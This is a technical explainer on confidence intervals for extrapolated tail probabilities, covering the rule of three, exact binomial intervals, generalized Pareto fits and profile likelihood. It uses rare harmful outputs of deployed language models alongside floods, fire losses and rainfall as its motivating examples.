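# Confidence intervals for tail probabilities extrapolated many orders of magnitude

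## Why counting failures cannot settle one-in-a-billion probabilities

A tail probability is the chance that a random quantity exceeds a very high level, such as the chance that a river tops a dyke or that a single insurance claim exceeds 300 million kroner. Often nobody has observed the event, so statisticians fit a model to the largest observations they have and extrapolate to the level in question. These methods belong to extreme value statistics, which *A horse racing between the block maxima method and the peak-over-threshold approach* (Bücher and Zhou, 2018) describes as "the art of extrapolation". An extrapolated estimate is of little use without some idea of how wrong it may be. Statisticians usually express this uncertainty as a confidence interval, a range that a fixed procedure computes from the data. The procedure's coverage is the share of repeated samples in which the range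 contains the true value, and it should be 95% for a 95% interval.

The problem is acute for language models because developers typically test a model on hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day (Jones, Tong and colleagues, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, 2025). By mid-2025 people were sending ChatGPT over 2.5 billion messages a day (UNU, *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*). Traffic has probably grown since then, because OpenAI now reports more than one billion active users (BNN Bloomberg, *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*, 2026).

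If each query produces some harmful behavior with probability p, then Q queries produce Q × p failures on average. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses this formula as a first approximation, assuming that queries are independent. At 2.5 billion messages a day, that means two or three failures a day if p = 10^-9 and 2,500 if p = 10^-6. A developer wants to know which probability is right but has only a few thousand tests to estimate it.

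### What a clean run of tests establishes

Suppose a developer runs n independent tests and sees no failure at all. One test passes with probability 1 − p, so all n pass with probability (1 − p)^n. If p were large, a clean run would be a remarkable piece of luck. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that luck has a probability of exactly 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. Even at n = 20, the rule gives 15%, where the exact answer is 14%. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended the rule to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), crediting a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. They applied it to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from a major vascular injury. These results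 were compatible with risks as high as 4 in 1,000 for the largest series and 12 in 100 for the smallest. Drug makers use the same calculation for side effects that never appeared in a trial, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes this calculation as a regulatory requirement.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates upper bounds on the rate of harmful output in AI safety benchmarks. If a model produces no harmful output in 520 prompts, the bound is 0.57%, and if it produces none in 2,100, the bound is 0.14%. The bound after n tests with no failures is about 3/n, so a developer would need three billion such tests to reach one in a billion. Ten thousand give a bound of 3 in 10,000, which is 300,000 times too high.

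Seeing no failures in 10,000 tests provides almost no information about rates this low, so a better formula would not help. The chance of seeing no failures is 99.999% if the failure probability p is 10^-9, and still 90.5% if p is 10^-5. The developer would therefore expect no failures at either rate, even though the rates differ by a factor of ten thousand.

The figure of three billion is also optimistic because it assumes independent tests. Benchmarks tend to contain families of prompts built from templates and paraphrases, and a model's answers within a family resemble one another. Kaur's example has 25 prompts to a family and a correlation of 0.1 between answers. The standard correction then leaves an effective sample of about 0.29n, which would raise the required number of prompts from three billion to ten billion. The test prompts must also resemble the real ones. Kaur shows that without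 some assumption linking the two, a test with no failures places no upper limit on the failure rate in deployment, because the failures could all come from prompts that the test rarely samples but users often send.

### Exact intervals, and how to judge their width

The Clopper-Pearson interval extends the same reasoning to any number of failures. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, apply it to the probability that a model answers one fixed prompt harmfully. With x failures in n tests, the upper end U of the 95% interval is the probability at which x or fewer failures would occur 2.5% of the time. The lower end L is the probability at which x or more would occur 2.5% of the time:

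Σ (j = 0 to x) C(n, j) U^j (1 − U)^(n−j) = 0.025

Σ (j = x to n) C(n, j) L^j (1 − L)^(n−j) = 0.025

Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j tests out of n. *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events* (McGrath and Burke, 2021) gives the solutions to these equations directly. L is the 2.5% quantile of a beta distribution with parameters x and n − x + 1, and U is the 97.5% quantile of one with parameters x + 1 and n − x. With no failures, L is zero and U is 1 − 0.025^(1/n), or about 3.7/n. This is a little above the rule of three because a two-sided interval allows only 2.5% error on the upper side.

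Statisticians call the interval exact because its coverage never falls below 95%, whatever the true p. This guarantee makes it somewhat too wide, so for rare events it needs about 40% more observations than the common approximate intervals to reach the same precision.

The exact interval is still not much use for a very rare event. One failure in 10,000 tests gives an interval from 2.5 × 10^-6 to 5.6 × 10^-4, so the upper end is about 220 times the lower. Nazeri and colleagues sampled answers to a single prompt at two temperatures, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. At the lower temperature they saw no harmful answers, so the lower bound stayed at zero. At the higher temperature they saw four, and the ends of the interval jumped as harmful answers appeared.

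The width of an interval has to be judged against the size of p. An interval like the one above is less than a thousandth wide, which is narrow in absolute terms but not relative to a very small p. A margin of error of 0.0004 is more than precise enough for most opinion polls, but around a true probability of one in a million it gives an interval from 0 to 0.000401, about 400 times that probability. McGrath and Burke therefore recommend setting the margin as a fraction of p, between 10% and 50%. With a 50% margin, their simplest sample-size formula requires roughly 15/p observations, which is 15 million when p is 10^-6 and 15 billion when p is 10^-9.

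Even a 50% margin of error is unrealistic for extrapolated probabilities, so the natural measure of an interval's width is the ratio of its upper end to its lower end, or the number of factors of ten between them. An interval from 10^-12 to 10^-6 spans six orders of magnitude. At 2.5 billion messages a day, those ends correspond to one failure in 400 days and 2,500 failures a day.

### From outcomes to scores

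Extrapolation can estimate rarer probabilities than counting can because it uses more information from each test. A pass/fail record gives the same result for a query that nearly produced a harmful answer and one that never would have, whereas a continuous score distinguishes them. Jones and colleagues start from a score called the elicitation probability, which is the probability that one fixed query makes the model produce a given behavior when its output is sampled. A query with an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000 will almost always pass a single test, but it is far more likely to produce the behavior than a query at 1 in a trillion.

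Insurers record the size of each claim, which gives them more information than a count of extreme losses. *Consistency of full-sample bootstrap for estimating high-quantile, tail probability, and tail index* (Litvinova and Silvapulle, 2020) uses a well-known set of 2,156 Danish fire losses, each above one million kroner. Three exceed 100 million and none exceeds 300 million, so counting gives an estimated probability of zero for a loss above 300 million, which is not credible. The sizes of the large losses in the data show how quickly the probability falls as losses grow, and a fitted curve can extend that rate of decline beyond the largest observed loss.

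The exceedance probability p(x) of a level x is the probability that the score X of one observation is larger than x. Inverting p gives the return level, which is the level exceeded on average once in a stated number of observations (or years, for floods). The one-in-a-billion return level is the x at which p(x) = 10^-9. To estimate either quantity, the analyst picks a threshold b that is high but still well inside the data, and keeps only the k observations out of n that lie above it, called the exceedances. The threshold is usually the (k+1)-th largest observation.

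What shape should the curve have above b? For a very wide class of distributions, the amounts by which observations exceed a threshold come closer and closer, after rescaling, to one family of distributions as the threshold rises. That family is the generalized Pareto model, and no other non-degenerate limit is possible. In Bücher and Zhou's form, for an amount y above the threshold,

P(X > b + y, given X > b) ≈ (1 + γy/a)^(−1/γ)

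The scale a is the unit for measuring distances above the threshold. The shape parameter γ, sometimes written ξ, determines the type of tail.

When γ is positive, the tail is heavy, and far from the threshold, doubling the distance from it divides the probability by 2^(1/γ). When γ is zero, the formula becomes exp(−y/a), and each increase of a in y divides the probability by about 2.7. When γ is negative, the distribution has an upper limit at a distance a/|γ| above the threshold, beyond which the probability is zero.

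Small differences in γ matter a great deal. Take a threshold that 1% of observations pass, and a level 16.1 scale units above it:

| Shape γ | Kind of tail | Familiar distributions with this sign of γ | Exceedance probability at that level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | heavy | Student's t, Cauchy | 6.8 × 10^-7 |
| 0 | exponential-like | exponential, normal, gamma | 10^-9 |
| −0.1 | upper limit | uniform, beta | 0 |

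Putting the share above the threshold together with the fitted curve gives the estimator of the exceedance probability, where hats mark fitted values:

p̂(x) = (k/n) (1 + γ̂(x − b)/â)^(−1/γ̂)

If γ̂ is negative and x lies beyond the fitted upper limit, the estimate is zero. The first factor, k/n, is the fraction of observations that exceed the threshold, and it is fairly reliable when there are a decent number of exceedances. The second factor comes entirely from the model. How heavily the estimate relies on the model depends on the extrapolation factor, d = k/(np), which is the ratio of the probability of passing the threshold to the probability being estimated. The same d appears in the matching estimator of a return level, x̂ = b + â(d^γ̂ − 1)/γ̂, which becomes b + â ln d when γ̂ is zero.

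### A fixed probability and a future maximum

As long as the model and its stream of queries stay the same, the probability of exceeding a given level is fixed but unknown, and a confidence interval for it should shrink as data accumulate. The highest score among the next billion queries is random, so it would vary even if the analyst knew the tail perfectly. If p(x) is the probability that a query's score exceeds x, then N independent queries all stay below x with probability (1 − p(x))^N, or about exp(−N p(x)). A billion queries therefore have about a 37% chance of never reaching the one-in-a-billion return level, even though they reach it once on average.

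A range meant to contain the future maximum is a prediction interval, and it must allow for the randomness of the maximum itself as well as uncertainty in the fit. Even if the tail were known exactly, the middle 95% of outcomes for the maximum of a billion queries would run from the level with exceedance probability 3.7 × 10^-9 to the level with 2.5 × 10^-11, and no amount of testing would narrow that range. Jones and colleagues check their forecasts against maxima of this kind and note that this randomness makes perfect forecasts impossible.

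After n tests without a failure, the rule of three gives 3/n as a 95% upper confidence bound on the failure probability, so three bounds the expected number of failures in another n tests. Even in this simple setting, some users have mistaken three for a bound on the actual number. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, put the confidence in that bound at between 87.5% and 93.75%. The higher figure comes from supposing that two equal runs contain four failures between them. Each failure is equally likely to land in either run, so all four land in the second with probability 1/16, or 6.25%. Tuyl and colleagues suggest a rule of four for the number of events.

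### The standard case

To compare methods on equal terms, suppose that 1% of observations pass the threshold and the target probability is 10^-9, so that d = 0.01/10^-9 = 10^7. With n = 1,000 tests there are k = 10 exceedances, and Jones and colleagues likewise fit their forecasts to the top 10 scores. With n = 10,000 there are k = 100.

The larger test set gives ten times as many exceedances but doesn't change d. An analyst with 10,000 tests could instead raise the threshold and keep only the top ten, which cuts d to 10^6. The extrapolation is shorter and the model is probably more accurate, but the fit again uses only ten data points. Bücher and Zhou describe the general trade-off: the variance of the estimate of γ falls in proportion to 1/k, while its bias depends on how well the generalized Pareto form describes the data above the threshold.

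Statisticians usually check their intervals at extrapolation factors far below ten million. Litvinova and Silvapulle, for example, simulated samples of 1,000 and reported coverage for a target probability of 0.0005. Fitting the top 100 observations there would give an extrapolation factor of d = 200, which is 50,000 times smaller than in the standard case.

The analyst must also choose between a fixed-shape fit, which assumes γ = 0 and estimates only the scale, and a free-shape fit, which estimates γ as well from the same few exceedances. For a maximum likelihood fit with γ near zero, the standard error of γ̂ is roughly 1/√k for k exceedances, or 0.32 for ten and 0.1 for a hundred.

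## How quickly the interval widens with extrapolation distance

An extrapolated probability becomes less certain as the level moves away from the data, and the extrapolation factor d measures how far away it is. Because the width that matters is a ratio, it is easiest to work with the logarithm of the estimate. The standard error of ln p̂ is the typical size of its error over repeated samples. When there are many exceedances, it is about

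SE(ln p̂) ≈ σ(γ) · w(d) / √k

w(d) = d^(−γ) ∫ (s = 1 to d) s^(γ−1) ln s ds

An approximate 95% interval for ln p extends 1.96 standard errors either side of ln p̂, so the interval for p runs from p̂ / exp(1.96 SE) to p̂ × exp(1.96 SE). With a standard error of 1, each limit is a factor of about 7 from p̂. With a standard error of 2, the factor is about 50.

Litvinova and Silvapulle state this result and its conditions. The √k factor reflects the usual gain in precision from more data, so *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) calls k the effective sample size. σ(γ) depends on the fitting method and is usually close to 1. The factor that matters most is w(d), which can reach the hundreds.

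### How an error in the shape grows with distance

Suppose the true shape is γ = 0, and let z = (x − b)/a be the distance from the threshold to the level x in scale units. Taking logarithms of the estimator of the exceedance probability gives

ln p̂ = ln(k/n) − (1/γ̂) ln(1 + γ̂z)

When γ̂z is small, (1/γ̂) ln(1 + γ̂z) is close to z − γ̂z²/2, so

ln p̂ ≈ ln(k/n) − z + γ̂z²/2

The true log probability is ln(k/n) − z, so the last term is the error. An exponential tail falls by a factor of d over ln d scale units, so z = ln d at the target and the error is γ̂(ln d)²/2. For d = 10^7, ln d is 16.1 and (ln d)²/2 is 130. With 100 exceedances, γ̂ is typically wrong by about 0.1, so ln p̂ is typically wrong by about 13.

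Li (2004), in *On Extreme Value Approximation to Tails of Distribution Functions*, plots 1,877 sea levels measured during winter storms at Delfzijl on the Dutch coast between 1882 and 1991. One aim is to find the level with an exceedance probability of 0.0001, which is rarer than one in 1,877. The vertical axis is minus the logarithm of the exceedance probability, so an exponential tail is a straight line and any other tail is curved. If an analyst assumes a straight line, a mistake in its slope causes an error that grows in proportion to the distance from the data. If the analyst also estimates the curvature, a mistake there causes an error that grows roughly with the square of the distance.

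For other shapes, differentiating ln p̂ with respect to γ at a fixed level x gives the multiplier in closed form, which is the same as the integral above:

w(d) = (ln d)/γ − (1 − d^(−γ))/γ²

The scale estimate â is also uncertain. A relative error in â changes ln p̂ by that error times (1 − d^(−γ))/γ, which is ln d when γ = 0. At long distances the scale has much less effect than the shape. For example, when γ = 0 and ln d is 16, the multiplier is 16 for an error in the scale and (ln d)²/2, or about 130, for an error in the shape.

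Drees, Ferreira and de Haan (2004), in *On maximum likelihood estimation of the extreme value index*, work out how large the two errors are and how they move together. For a maximum likelihood fit with γ above −1/2 and negligible bias, they find approximately

Var(γ̂) = (1 + γ)²/k

Var(â/a) = (2 + 2γ + γ²)/k

Cov(γ̂, â/a) = −(1 + γ)/k

If γ is zero or positive, the error in the shape dominates at long distances and σ(γ) is 1 + γ. If γ is negative, the errors in the scale and the threshold remain comparable to the error in the shape however far the analyst extrapolates. Combining the three errors gives σ(γ) = (1 + γ)√(1 + 2γ). Litvinova and Silvapulle use a moment-based estimator, which has slightly different constants. Both methods have σ = 1 at γ = 0.

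The negative covariance between the shape and scale estimates slightly reduces the standard error. A sample that makes the tail look too heavy also tends to make the scale look too small, and the two errors partly cancel. The formula for SE(ln p̂) omits this effect because it fades as d grows, but at d = 10^7, with γ = 0 and k = 100, including all the terms still lowers the standard error from 13.0 to 11.5.

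### Three rates of growth

For a heavy tail, w(d) eventually grows like (ln d)/γ. Each extra factor of ten in d then adds about the same amount to the standard error, up to 13.8/√k when γ = 0.2. This growth is slower for heavier tails because their probability falls more slowly with distance, so misjudging the tail's shape causes a smaller error in the probability.

At γ = 0 the standard error grows as (ln d)²/2, so doubling the number of orders of magnitude in d quadruples it. With 100 exceedances, the formula gives an interval of about a factor of 8 each way at d = 100 and a factor of 4,000 each way at d = 10,000. These figures are somewhat too large because the formula neglects a cancellation that is stronger at short distances. A fixed-shape fit to the same data gives factors of 2.5 and 6 at those distances.

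For a tail with an upper limit, w(d) grows like d^|γ|/γ², a power of d rather than of log d. Near the limit, the exceedance probability falls steeply towards zero, so a small error in the estimated limit can change the probability estimate by many orders of magnitude.

An analyst has to estimate the sign of γ from the data, so they don't know in advance which of these rates applies. With γ̂ = 0.05 and a standard error of 0.1, all three rates remain plausible.

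### The standard case with 100 exceedances

In a fixed-shape fit, the maximum likelihood estimate of the scale is the average amount by which the k exceedances pass the threshold, and the relative error of this average is 1/√k. The level is ln d scale units away, so

SE(ln p̂) ≈ (ln d)/√k

For d = 10^7 and k = 100, this is 16.1/10, or about 1.6, and the 95% interval extends roughly a factor of 24 in each direction. If the estimate is 10^-9, the interval runs from about 4 × 10^-11 to 2.4 × 10^-8. At 2.5 billion messages a day, that means between about one failure every ten days and 59 a day. If the tail is exponential, the interval rules out thousands of failures a day.

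A free-shape fit to the same 100 exceedances does far worse:

| Fit and true shape | Multiplier | SE of ln p̂ | 95% interval, orders of magnitude each way | Exceedances needed for a factor of ten each way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed shape, γ = 0 | 16.1 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 190 |
| Free shape, γ = 0.2 | 57 | 6.8 | 6 | 3,300 |
| Free shape, γ = 0 | 130 | 13.0 | 11 | 12,000 |
| Free shape, γ = −0.2 | 522 | 32 | 28 | 76,000 |

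The multiplier is ln d for the fixed-shape fit and w(d) for the others, and the last column keeps d at 10^7.

The free-shape figures show that the data contain almost no information about the target once the shape is uncertain. They cannot be actual widths, because eleven orders of magnitude above 10^-9 is a probability of about 100. Two analysts with the same 100 exceedances could report intervals of 1.4 and 11 orders of magnitude each way, differing only because the first assumed γ = 0 and the second did not.

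With only 1,000 tests and ten exceedances, every standard error is √10 times larger. The fixed-shape interval extends a factor of about 22,000 above and below the estimate. The free-shape standard error at γ = 0 is 41 natural-log units, which is too large to give a useful interval.

### Return levels can look much more certain

The matching formula for the return level is

SE(x̂) ≈ σ(γ) · a · q(d) / √k

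q(d) = ∫ (s = 1 to d) s^(γ−1) ln s ds = d^γ · w(d)

Carl, Padoan and Rizzelli (2025), in *Accurate Bayesian inference for tail risk extrapolation in time series*, prove that return levels from a maximum likelihood fit have errors of this size, even when successive observations are dependent. The function q grows like d^γ (ln d)/γ for heavy tails and like (ln d)²/2 at γ = 0. For a tail with an upper limit, q levels off at 1/γ² because the return level cannot exceed that limit.

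The two standard errors therefore rank the three tails in opposite orders. For d = 10^7 and k = 100, with distances in units of the scale a:

| Shape γ | Return level above the threshold | SE of the return level | Distance that divides the probability by about 2.7 at that level | SE of ln p̂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 121 | 171 | 25 | 6.8 |
| 0 | 16.1 | 13.0 | 1 | 13.0 |
| −0.2 | 4.8 | 1.3 | 0.04 | 32 |

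The last column is the third divided by the fourth. A given error in the level produces a larger error in the log probability where the tail falls more steeply. For γ = −0.2, the one-in-a-billion level is 4.8 scale units above the threshold, and the 95% interval extends about 2.5 units either side. The true exceedance probability is about 1 in 2,000 at the lower end of that interval and zero at the upper end, which lies beyond the distribution's limit, although the interval might look tolerable on a plot of scores.

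The contrast also appears in a simpler method for heavy tails. *Estimation and Inference of Extremal Quantile Treatment Effects for Heavy-Tailed Distributions* (Deuber, Li and colleagues, 2023) extrapolates from the threshold b with the formula x̂ = b · d^γ̂. Since ln x̂ = ln b + γ̂ ln d, any error in the shape estimate γ̂ is multiplied by ln d. The paper estimates γ with a version of the Hill estimator. The basic Hill estimator is the average of ln(X/b) over the exceedances and has a standard error of about γ/√k. *Extreme quantile regression in a proportional tail framework* (Bobbia, Dombry and Varron, 2020) derives the corresponding standard error for the log of the level, γ(ln d)/√k.

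When γ = 0.2, d = 10^7 and k = 100, this standard error is 0.32, and the return level is uncertain by a factor of about 1.9 each way. The same fit can be used to estimate the probability of exceeding a fixed level. The standard error of ln p̂ is that of ln x̂ divided by γ, which gives (ln d)/√k, or 1.6 again, so the probability is uncertain by a factor of 24 each way.

This agrees exactly with the fixed-shape result. If a variable follows a power law above b, its logarithm has an exponential tail, so using the Hill estimator amounts to a fixed-shape fit on the log scale. The interval is narrower because the method assumes a pure power law above the threshold, which is a stronger assumption than the generalized Pareto model makes.

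The relevant scale depends on the decision. An engineer building a dyke needs a height and can add a metre to cover the uncertainty. A developer estimating how many of a billion queries will exceed a fixed score needs a probability, which has the wider interval.

### How many exceedances would be enough

Setting 1.96 standard errors equal to ln 10 gives the number of exceedances needed for a factor of ten each way:

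k = (1.96 · σ(γ) · w(d) / ln 10)²

For a fixed-shape fit, ln d replaces σ(γ) · w(d), and the required number of exceedances at d = 10^7 is about 190. If 1% of tests exceed the threshold, that means 19,000 tests. A free-shape fit at γ = 0 needs about 12,000 exceedances, or 1.2 million tests. The required number is proportional to (ln d)^2 for the fixed-shape fit and (ln d)^4 for the free-shape fit.

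For comparison, a developer who only counts failures would need two billion tests to expect two failures at a rate of one in a billion. Two failures give an exact interval whose ends differ by a factor of 30, which is narrower than an interval extending a factor of ten each way. A free-shape extrapolation can therefore cut the number of tests more than a thousandfold, as long as the model holds all the way to the target. But a developer with 10,000 tests cannot reach 12,000 exceedances, even if every test counts as one.

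Narrower targets are expensive. A factor of two each way requires about 2,100 exceedances with the shape fixed and 135,000 with it free.

The formulas also help in choosing the threshold. Keeping only the top ten of 10,000 tests shortens the extrapolation to d = 10^6, but at γ = 0 it raises the standard error from 1.6 to 4.4 for a fixed-shape fit and from 13 to 30 for a free-shape fit. Lowering the threshold to keep the top 2% instead of the top 1% doubles k but adds only 0.7 to ln d, which is nearly enough to narrow the fixed-shape interval to a factor of ten each way. A lower threshold almost always reduces random error, but at the risk of bias from a poorer fit of the tail model.

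All these counts assume independent observations. Carl and colleagues show that dependence multiplies the variance of γ̂ by one plus the average number of other exceedances that accompany each exceedance. If a high score comes with three others on average, the variance is four times as large and the standard error doubles. Their result is for time series, but test prompts built from a common template probably have a similar effect. The developer would then need about four times as many exceedances for the same standard error.

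### Where the formula stops working

The formula is a large-sample approximation and is reliable only while the error it predicts is small. When estimating a probability, Litvinova and Silvapulle require w(d) to be much smaller than √k. For a return level, they require |ln(np)| to be much smaller than √k, where np is the expected number of observations in the whole sample beyond the target level. Carl and colleagues write the second condition in terms of ln d, which has much the same effect. These conditions describe growing samples, so they do not give a cut-off for any particular sample, but a value well above √k for any of these quantities is a clear warning.

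The free-shape standard case violates both conditions, because neither w(d) nor |log(np)| is small compared with √k. With k = 100 and γ = 0, √k is 10, w(d) is 130, and |log(np)| is 11.5, since np is 10^-5. With k = 10 the mismatch is worse, because √k falls to 3.2 while w(d) stays at 130 and |log(np)| rises to 13.8.

For heavy tails, Bobbia and colleagues show that the ratio of the estimated level to the true one converges to 1 as data accumulate if and only if the second condition holds. They describe this condition as a limit on extrapolation. If the target probability shrinks too quickly relative to the number of exceedances, more data are not guaranteed to bring the estimate closer to the true level.

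At γ = 0, the ratio of w(d) to √k is 13 in the standard case, compared with 1.4 for a fit to the top 100 observations in Litvinova and Silvapulle's simulations. *A Location-Invariant Estimator of Extremal Quantile Treatment Effects for Heavy-Tailed Distributions* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also extrapolates only a short distance beyond the data. It illustrates its method with 5,000 observations and a target probability of about 1.2 × 10^-4, so np is about 0.6.

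One measure of the practical range is the distance d at which w(d) equals √k, where the standard error is about one natural-log unit. At γ = 0, this distance is d = exp(√2 · k^(1/4)), which is about 12 for ten exceedances, 90 for a hundred, 2,800 for a thousand, and 1.4 million for ten thousand. With 10,000 tests and 100 exceedances, the free-shape fit therefore extends to probabilities of about 1 in 9,000, which is about as rare as the most extreme result in the sample.

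Some statisticians have looked for theory better suited to these conditions. Hoffmann and Börner (2019), in *Tail models and the statistical limit of accuracy in risk assessment*, derive the distribution, bias and variance of estimated return levels in finite samples, so the analyst doesn't need a large-sample approximation. de Valk (2013), in *Approximation of high quantiles from intermediate quantiles*, considers target probabilities that shrink like n^-τ, with τ > 1. The standard case fits, since 10^-9 is n^-2.25 when n = 10,000 and n^-3 when n = 1,000. For such targets, de Valk explores a different assumption about the tail, which places the regularity on the logarithm of the return level. This changes the model being extrapolated, so it doesn't fix intervals from a generalized Pareto fit.

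The fixed-shape result is much more reliable, even though its standard error of 1.6 is also not small. The exact distribution of the estimated scale is known for an exponential tail, and using it gives an interval that extends a factor of 27 below the estimate and 20 above, compared with 24 in each direction from the approximate formula.

The approximation fails for the free-shape fit because its derivation assumed that γ̂z was small, but with γ̂ = 0.1 and z = 16.1 it is 1.6. Suppose instead that γ̂ is put directly into the estimator, with a true shape of zero and a standard error of 0.1. If γ̂ comes out 1.96 standard errors too high, at about 0.2, the estimated probability is about 7 × 10^-6. That is 7,000 times too high, a serious error but far smaller than eleven orders of magnitude. If γ̂ comes out below −0.062, as it would in roughly one sample in four, the fitted upper limit is below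 the target level and the estimate is exactly zero.

With 12,000 exceedances, moving γ̂ by 1.96 standard errors raises the estimate by a factor of 7 or lowers it by a factor of 18, so the formula's factor of ten each way is about right. But with 100 exceedances, a realistic interval has to be lopsided, with an upper end a few orders of magnitude above the estimate and a lower end that may be zero.

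## Profile likelihood intervals

A profile likelihood interval contains every value of the target that fits the data nearly as well as the best-fitting value does, so it can be asymmetric, as an interval for a long extrapolation needs to be.

The likelihood of a set of parameter values is the probability density that the fitted model gives to the observed data at those values. For k exceedances that pass the threshold by amounts y₁ to y_k, the logarithm of the generalized Pareto likelihood is

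ℓ(a, γ) = −k ln a − (1 + 1/γ) Σ ln(1 + γy_i/a)

This function depends on the scale a and the shape γ, but the analyst wants an interval for a return level or an exceedance probability. The first step is therefore to rewrite the model so that the target is itself a parameter. Rearranging the return level formula gives

a = γ(x − b)/(d^γ − 1)

Substituting this for a leaves a log-likelihood in x and γ. Varga, Rakonczai and Zempléni (2013), in *Applications of threshold models and the weighted bootstrap for Hungarian precipitation data*, reparametrize the model by its quantile in this way to study heavy rain. For each candidate value of x, the analyst finds the γ that maximizes the log-likelihood and records that maximum. Repeating this for many candidates traces out the profile log-likelihood curve. The 95% interval consists of all candidates whose profile log-likelihood is within 1.92 of the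 curve's highest point.

The same equation also gives the interval for an exceedance probability, except that the level x stays fixed and d = k/(np) changes with each candidate p. A level x is therefore in the interval for the return level of p exactly when p is in the interval for the exceedance probability of x.

### Where 1.92 comes from

Near its peak, a log-likelihood usually looks like an upside-down parabola. If the target's true value is ψ, with estimate ψ̂ and standard error SE, the log-likelihood at ψ is below its peak by about (ψ̂ − ψ)²/(2 SE²). In large samples, (ψ̂ − ψ)/SE behaves like a standard normal variable, which lies within 1.96 of zero 95% of the time. Its square is then below 1.96² = 3.84 about 95% of the time, and this drop from the peak, which is about half that square, is below 1.92 equally often.

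That square has a chi-squared distribution, with one degree of freedom because the analyst fixes a single quantity at each candidate value. *A simulation study of the estimation quality in the double-Cox model* (2022), which concerns survival data, describes the procedure as inverting a likelihood ratio test, so the interval contains every value that the test would not reject. A drop of 1.92 in the log-likelihood means that the likelihood has fallen to about 15% of its maximum.

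A profile likelihood interval works if some rescaling of p, such as its logarithm, makes the profile log-likelihood roughly parabolic. The analyst doesn't need to know which rescaling does this, because rescaling moves the candidate values along the axis without changing their likelihoods.

### The standard case with the shape fixed

If γ = 0, each candidate p determines the scale, and there is nothing left to maximize over. Let r be the ratio of the true scale to the estimated scale. The log-likelihood is −k ln a − Σ y_i/a, and â is the average of the y_i, so the drop from the peak is k(ln r + 1/r − 1). The interval contains every r that satisfies

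2k(ln r + 1/r − 1) ≤ 3.84

Suppose the estimated probability is 10^-9. The level then lies 16.1 estimated scale units above the threshold, or 16.1/r true ones, and the true probability is 0.01 exp(−16.1/r). Solving for r gives these intervals:

| Exceedances | r | 95% interval for p | Expected events per billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.57 to 2.00 | 5 × 10^-15 to 3 × 10^-6 | 0.000005 to 3,100 |
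| 100 | 0.83 to 1.22 | 3 × 10^-11 to 2 × 10^-8 | 0.03 to 19 |

With ten exceedances, the estimated scale may be wrong by a factor of two. Because the scale enters the tail probability through an exponential, the interval for that probability spans almost nine orders of magnitude. With a hundred exceedances, the interval is only slightly asymmetric, extending from a factor of 29 below the estimate to a factor of 19 above it.

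With ten exceedances, the interval given by the 1.92 rule covers the true probability in 94.8% of samples, as calculated from the exact distribution of â. The true value lies above the interval in 3.2% of samples and below it in 2.0%.

These intervals treat the fraction of observations above the threshold, 1%, as known, although it is also estimated from the sample. This has little effect because uncertainty in the fraction adds only about 1/k to the variance of ln p̂, while uncertainty in the scale adds (ln d)²/k, which is 260 times as much.

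### Why symmetric intervals fail

The usual alternative is the delta method, which treats the target as a linear function of the fitted parameters near their estimates. It gives the usual interval of 1.96 standard errors each way. The result depends on which version of the target the analyst chooses. For the fixed-shape fit to ten exceedances:

| Method | Lower limit for p | Upper limit for p |
|---|---|---|
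| Delta method on p | −9 × 10^-9 | 1.1 × 10^-8 |
| Delta method on ln p | 5 × 10^-14 | 2 × 10^-5 |
| Delta method on the scale, converted to p | 4 × 10^-21 | 5 × 10^-7 |
| Profile likelihood | 5 × 10^-15 | 3 × 10^-6 |

The three delta intervals use the same data and model, but their upper limits differ by a factor of up to 2,000. The interval on p includes negative probabilities, and its upper limit is far too low when the scale is underestimated, because p̂ and its standard error are then both too small. It covers the true value in only about 63% of samples with ten exceedances and 80% with a hundred, and when it misses, it almost always underestimates the risk. Computing the interval on ln p fixes most of these problems in this simple model, but not when the shape parameter is also estimated.

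With 100 exceedances, γ = 0 and a free shape parameter, the one-in-10,000 return level is 4.6 scale units above the threshold, and its delta-method interval starts at 3.1. The one-in-a-billion level is 16.1 units above, but its interval starts 6.4 units below the threshold, even though a rarer event cannot have a lower return level. *Inference for extreme values under threshold-based stopping rules* (Barlow, Sherlock and Tawn, 2019) gives this kind of contradiction as a drawback of the delta method and uses profile likelihood for its return levels.

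Rainfall data from Venezuela show the asymmetry. In December 1999, about 911 mm of rain fell in three days on the coastal state of Vargas, and the landslides killed an estimated 30,000 people. Belzile and Davison (2020), in *Improved inference on risk measures for univariate extremes*, fit a generalized Pareto model to daily totals from 1961 until the month before the storm, using 142 exceedances of 27 mm. They estimate the median of the largest daily total in 50 years at 148 mm, with a 95% profile interval from 109 to 247 mm. The interval reaches 39 mm below the estimate and 99 mm above it, at an extrapolation factor of only about 270. On December 15 alone, 410 mm fell. The interval is for a median, so one larger total does not prove it wrong, but a symmetric interval would have made such a storm look even more remote.

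### The standard case with the shape free

When the shape parameter is free, the profile must be computed numerically. Averaging the log-likelihood over samples from an exponential tail gives the profile for a typical sample, which peaks at p = 10^-9. The 95% interval runs from zero to about 9 × 10^-6 with 100 exceedances, and from zero to about 6 × 10^-4 with ten.

The lower limit is zero because the profile log-likelihood curve flattens before it has dropped by the cut-off of 1.92. As the candidate p shrinks, the best-fitting tail acquires an endpoint just above the level x. For 100 typical exceedances, the log-likelihood of such a tail is only about 0.2 below that of an exponential tail, so the drop stays under 1.92 however small p becomes. The zero is not a numerical fault, since the data are compatible with a score that can never reach x.

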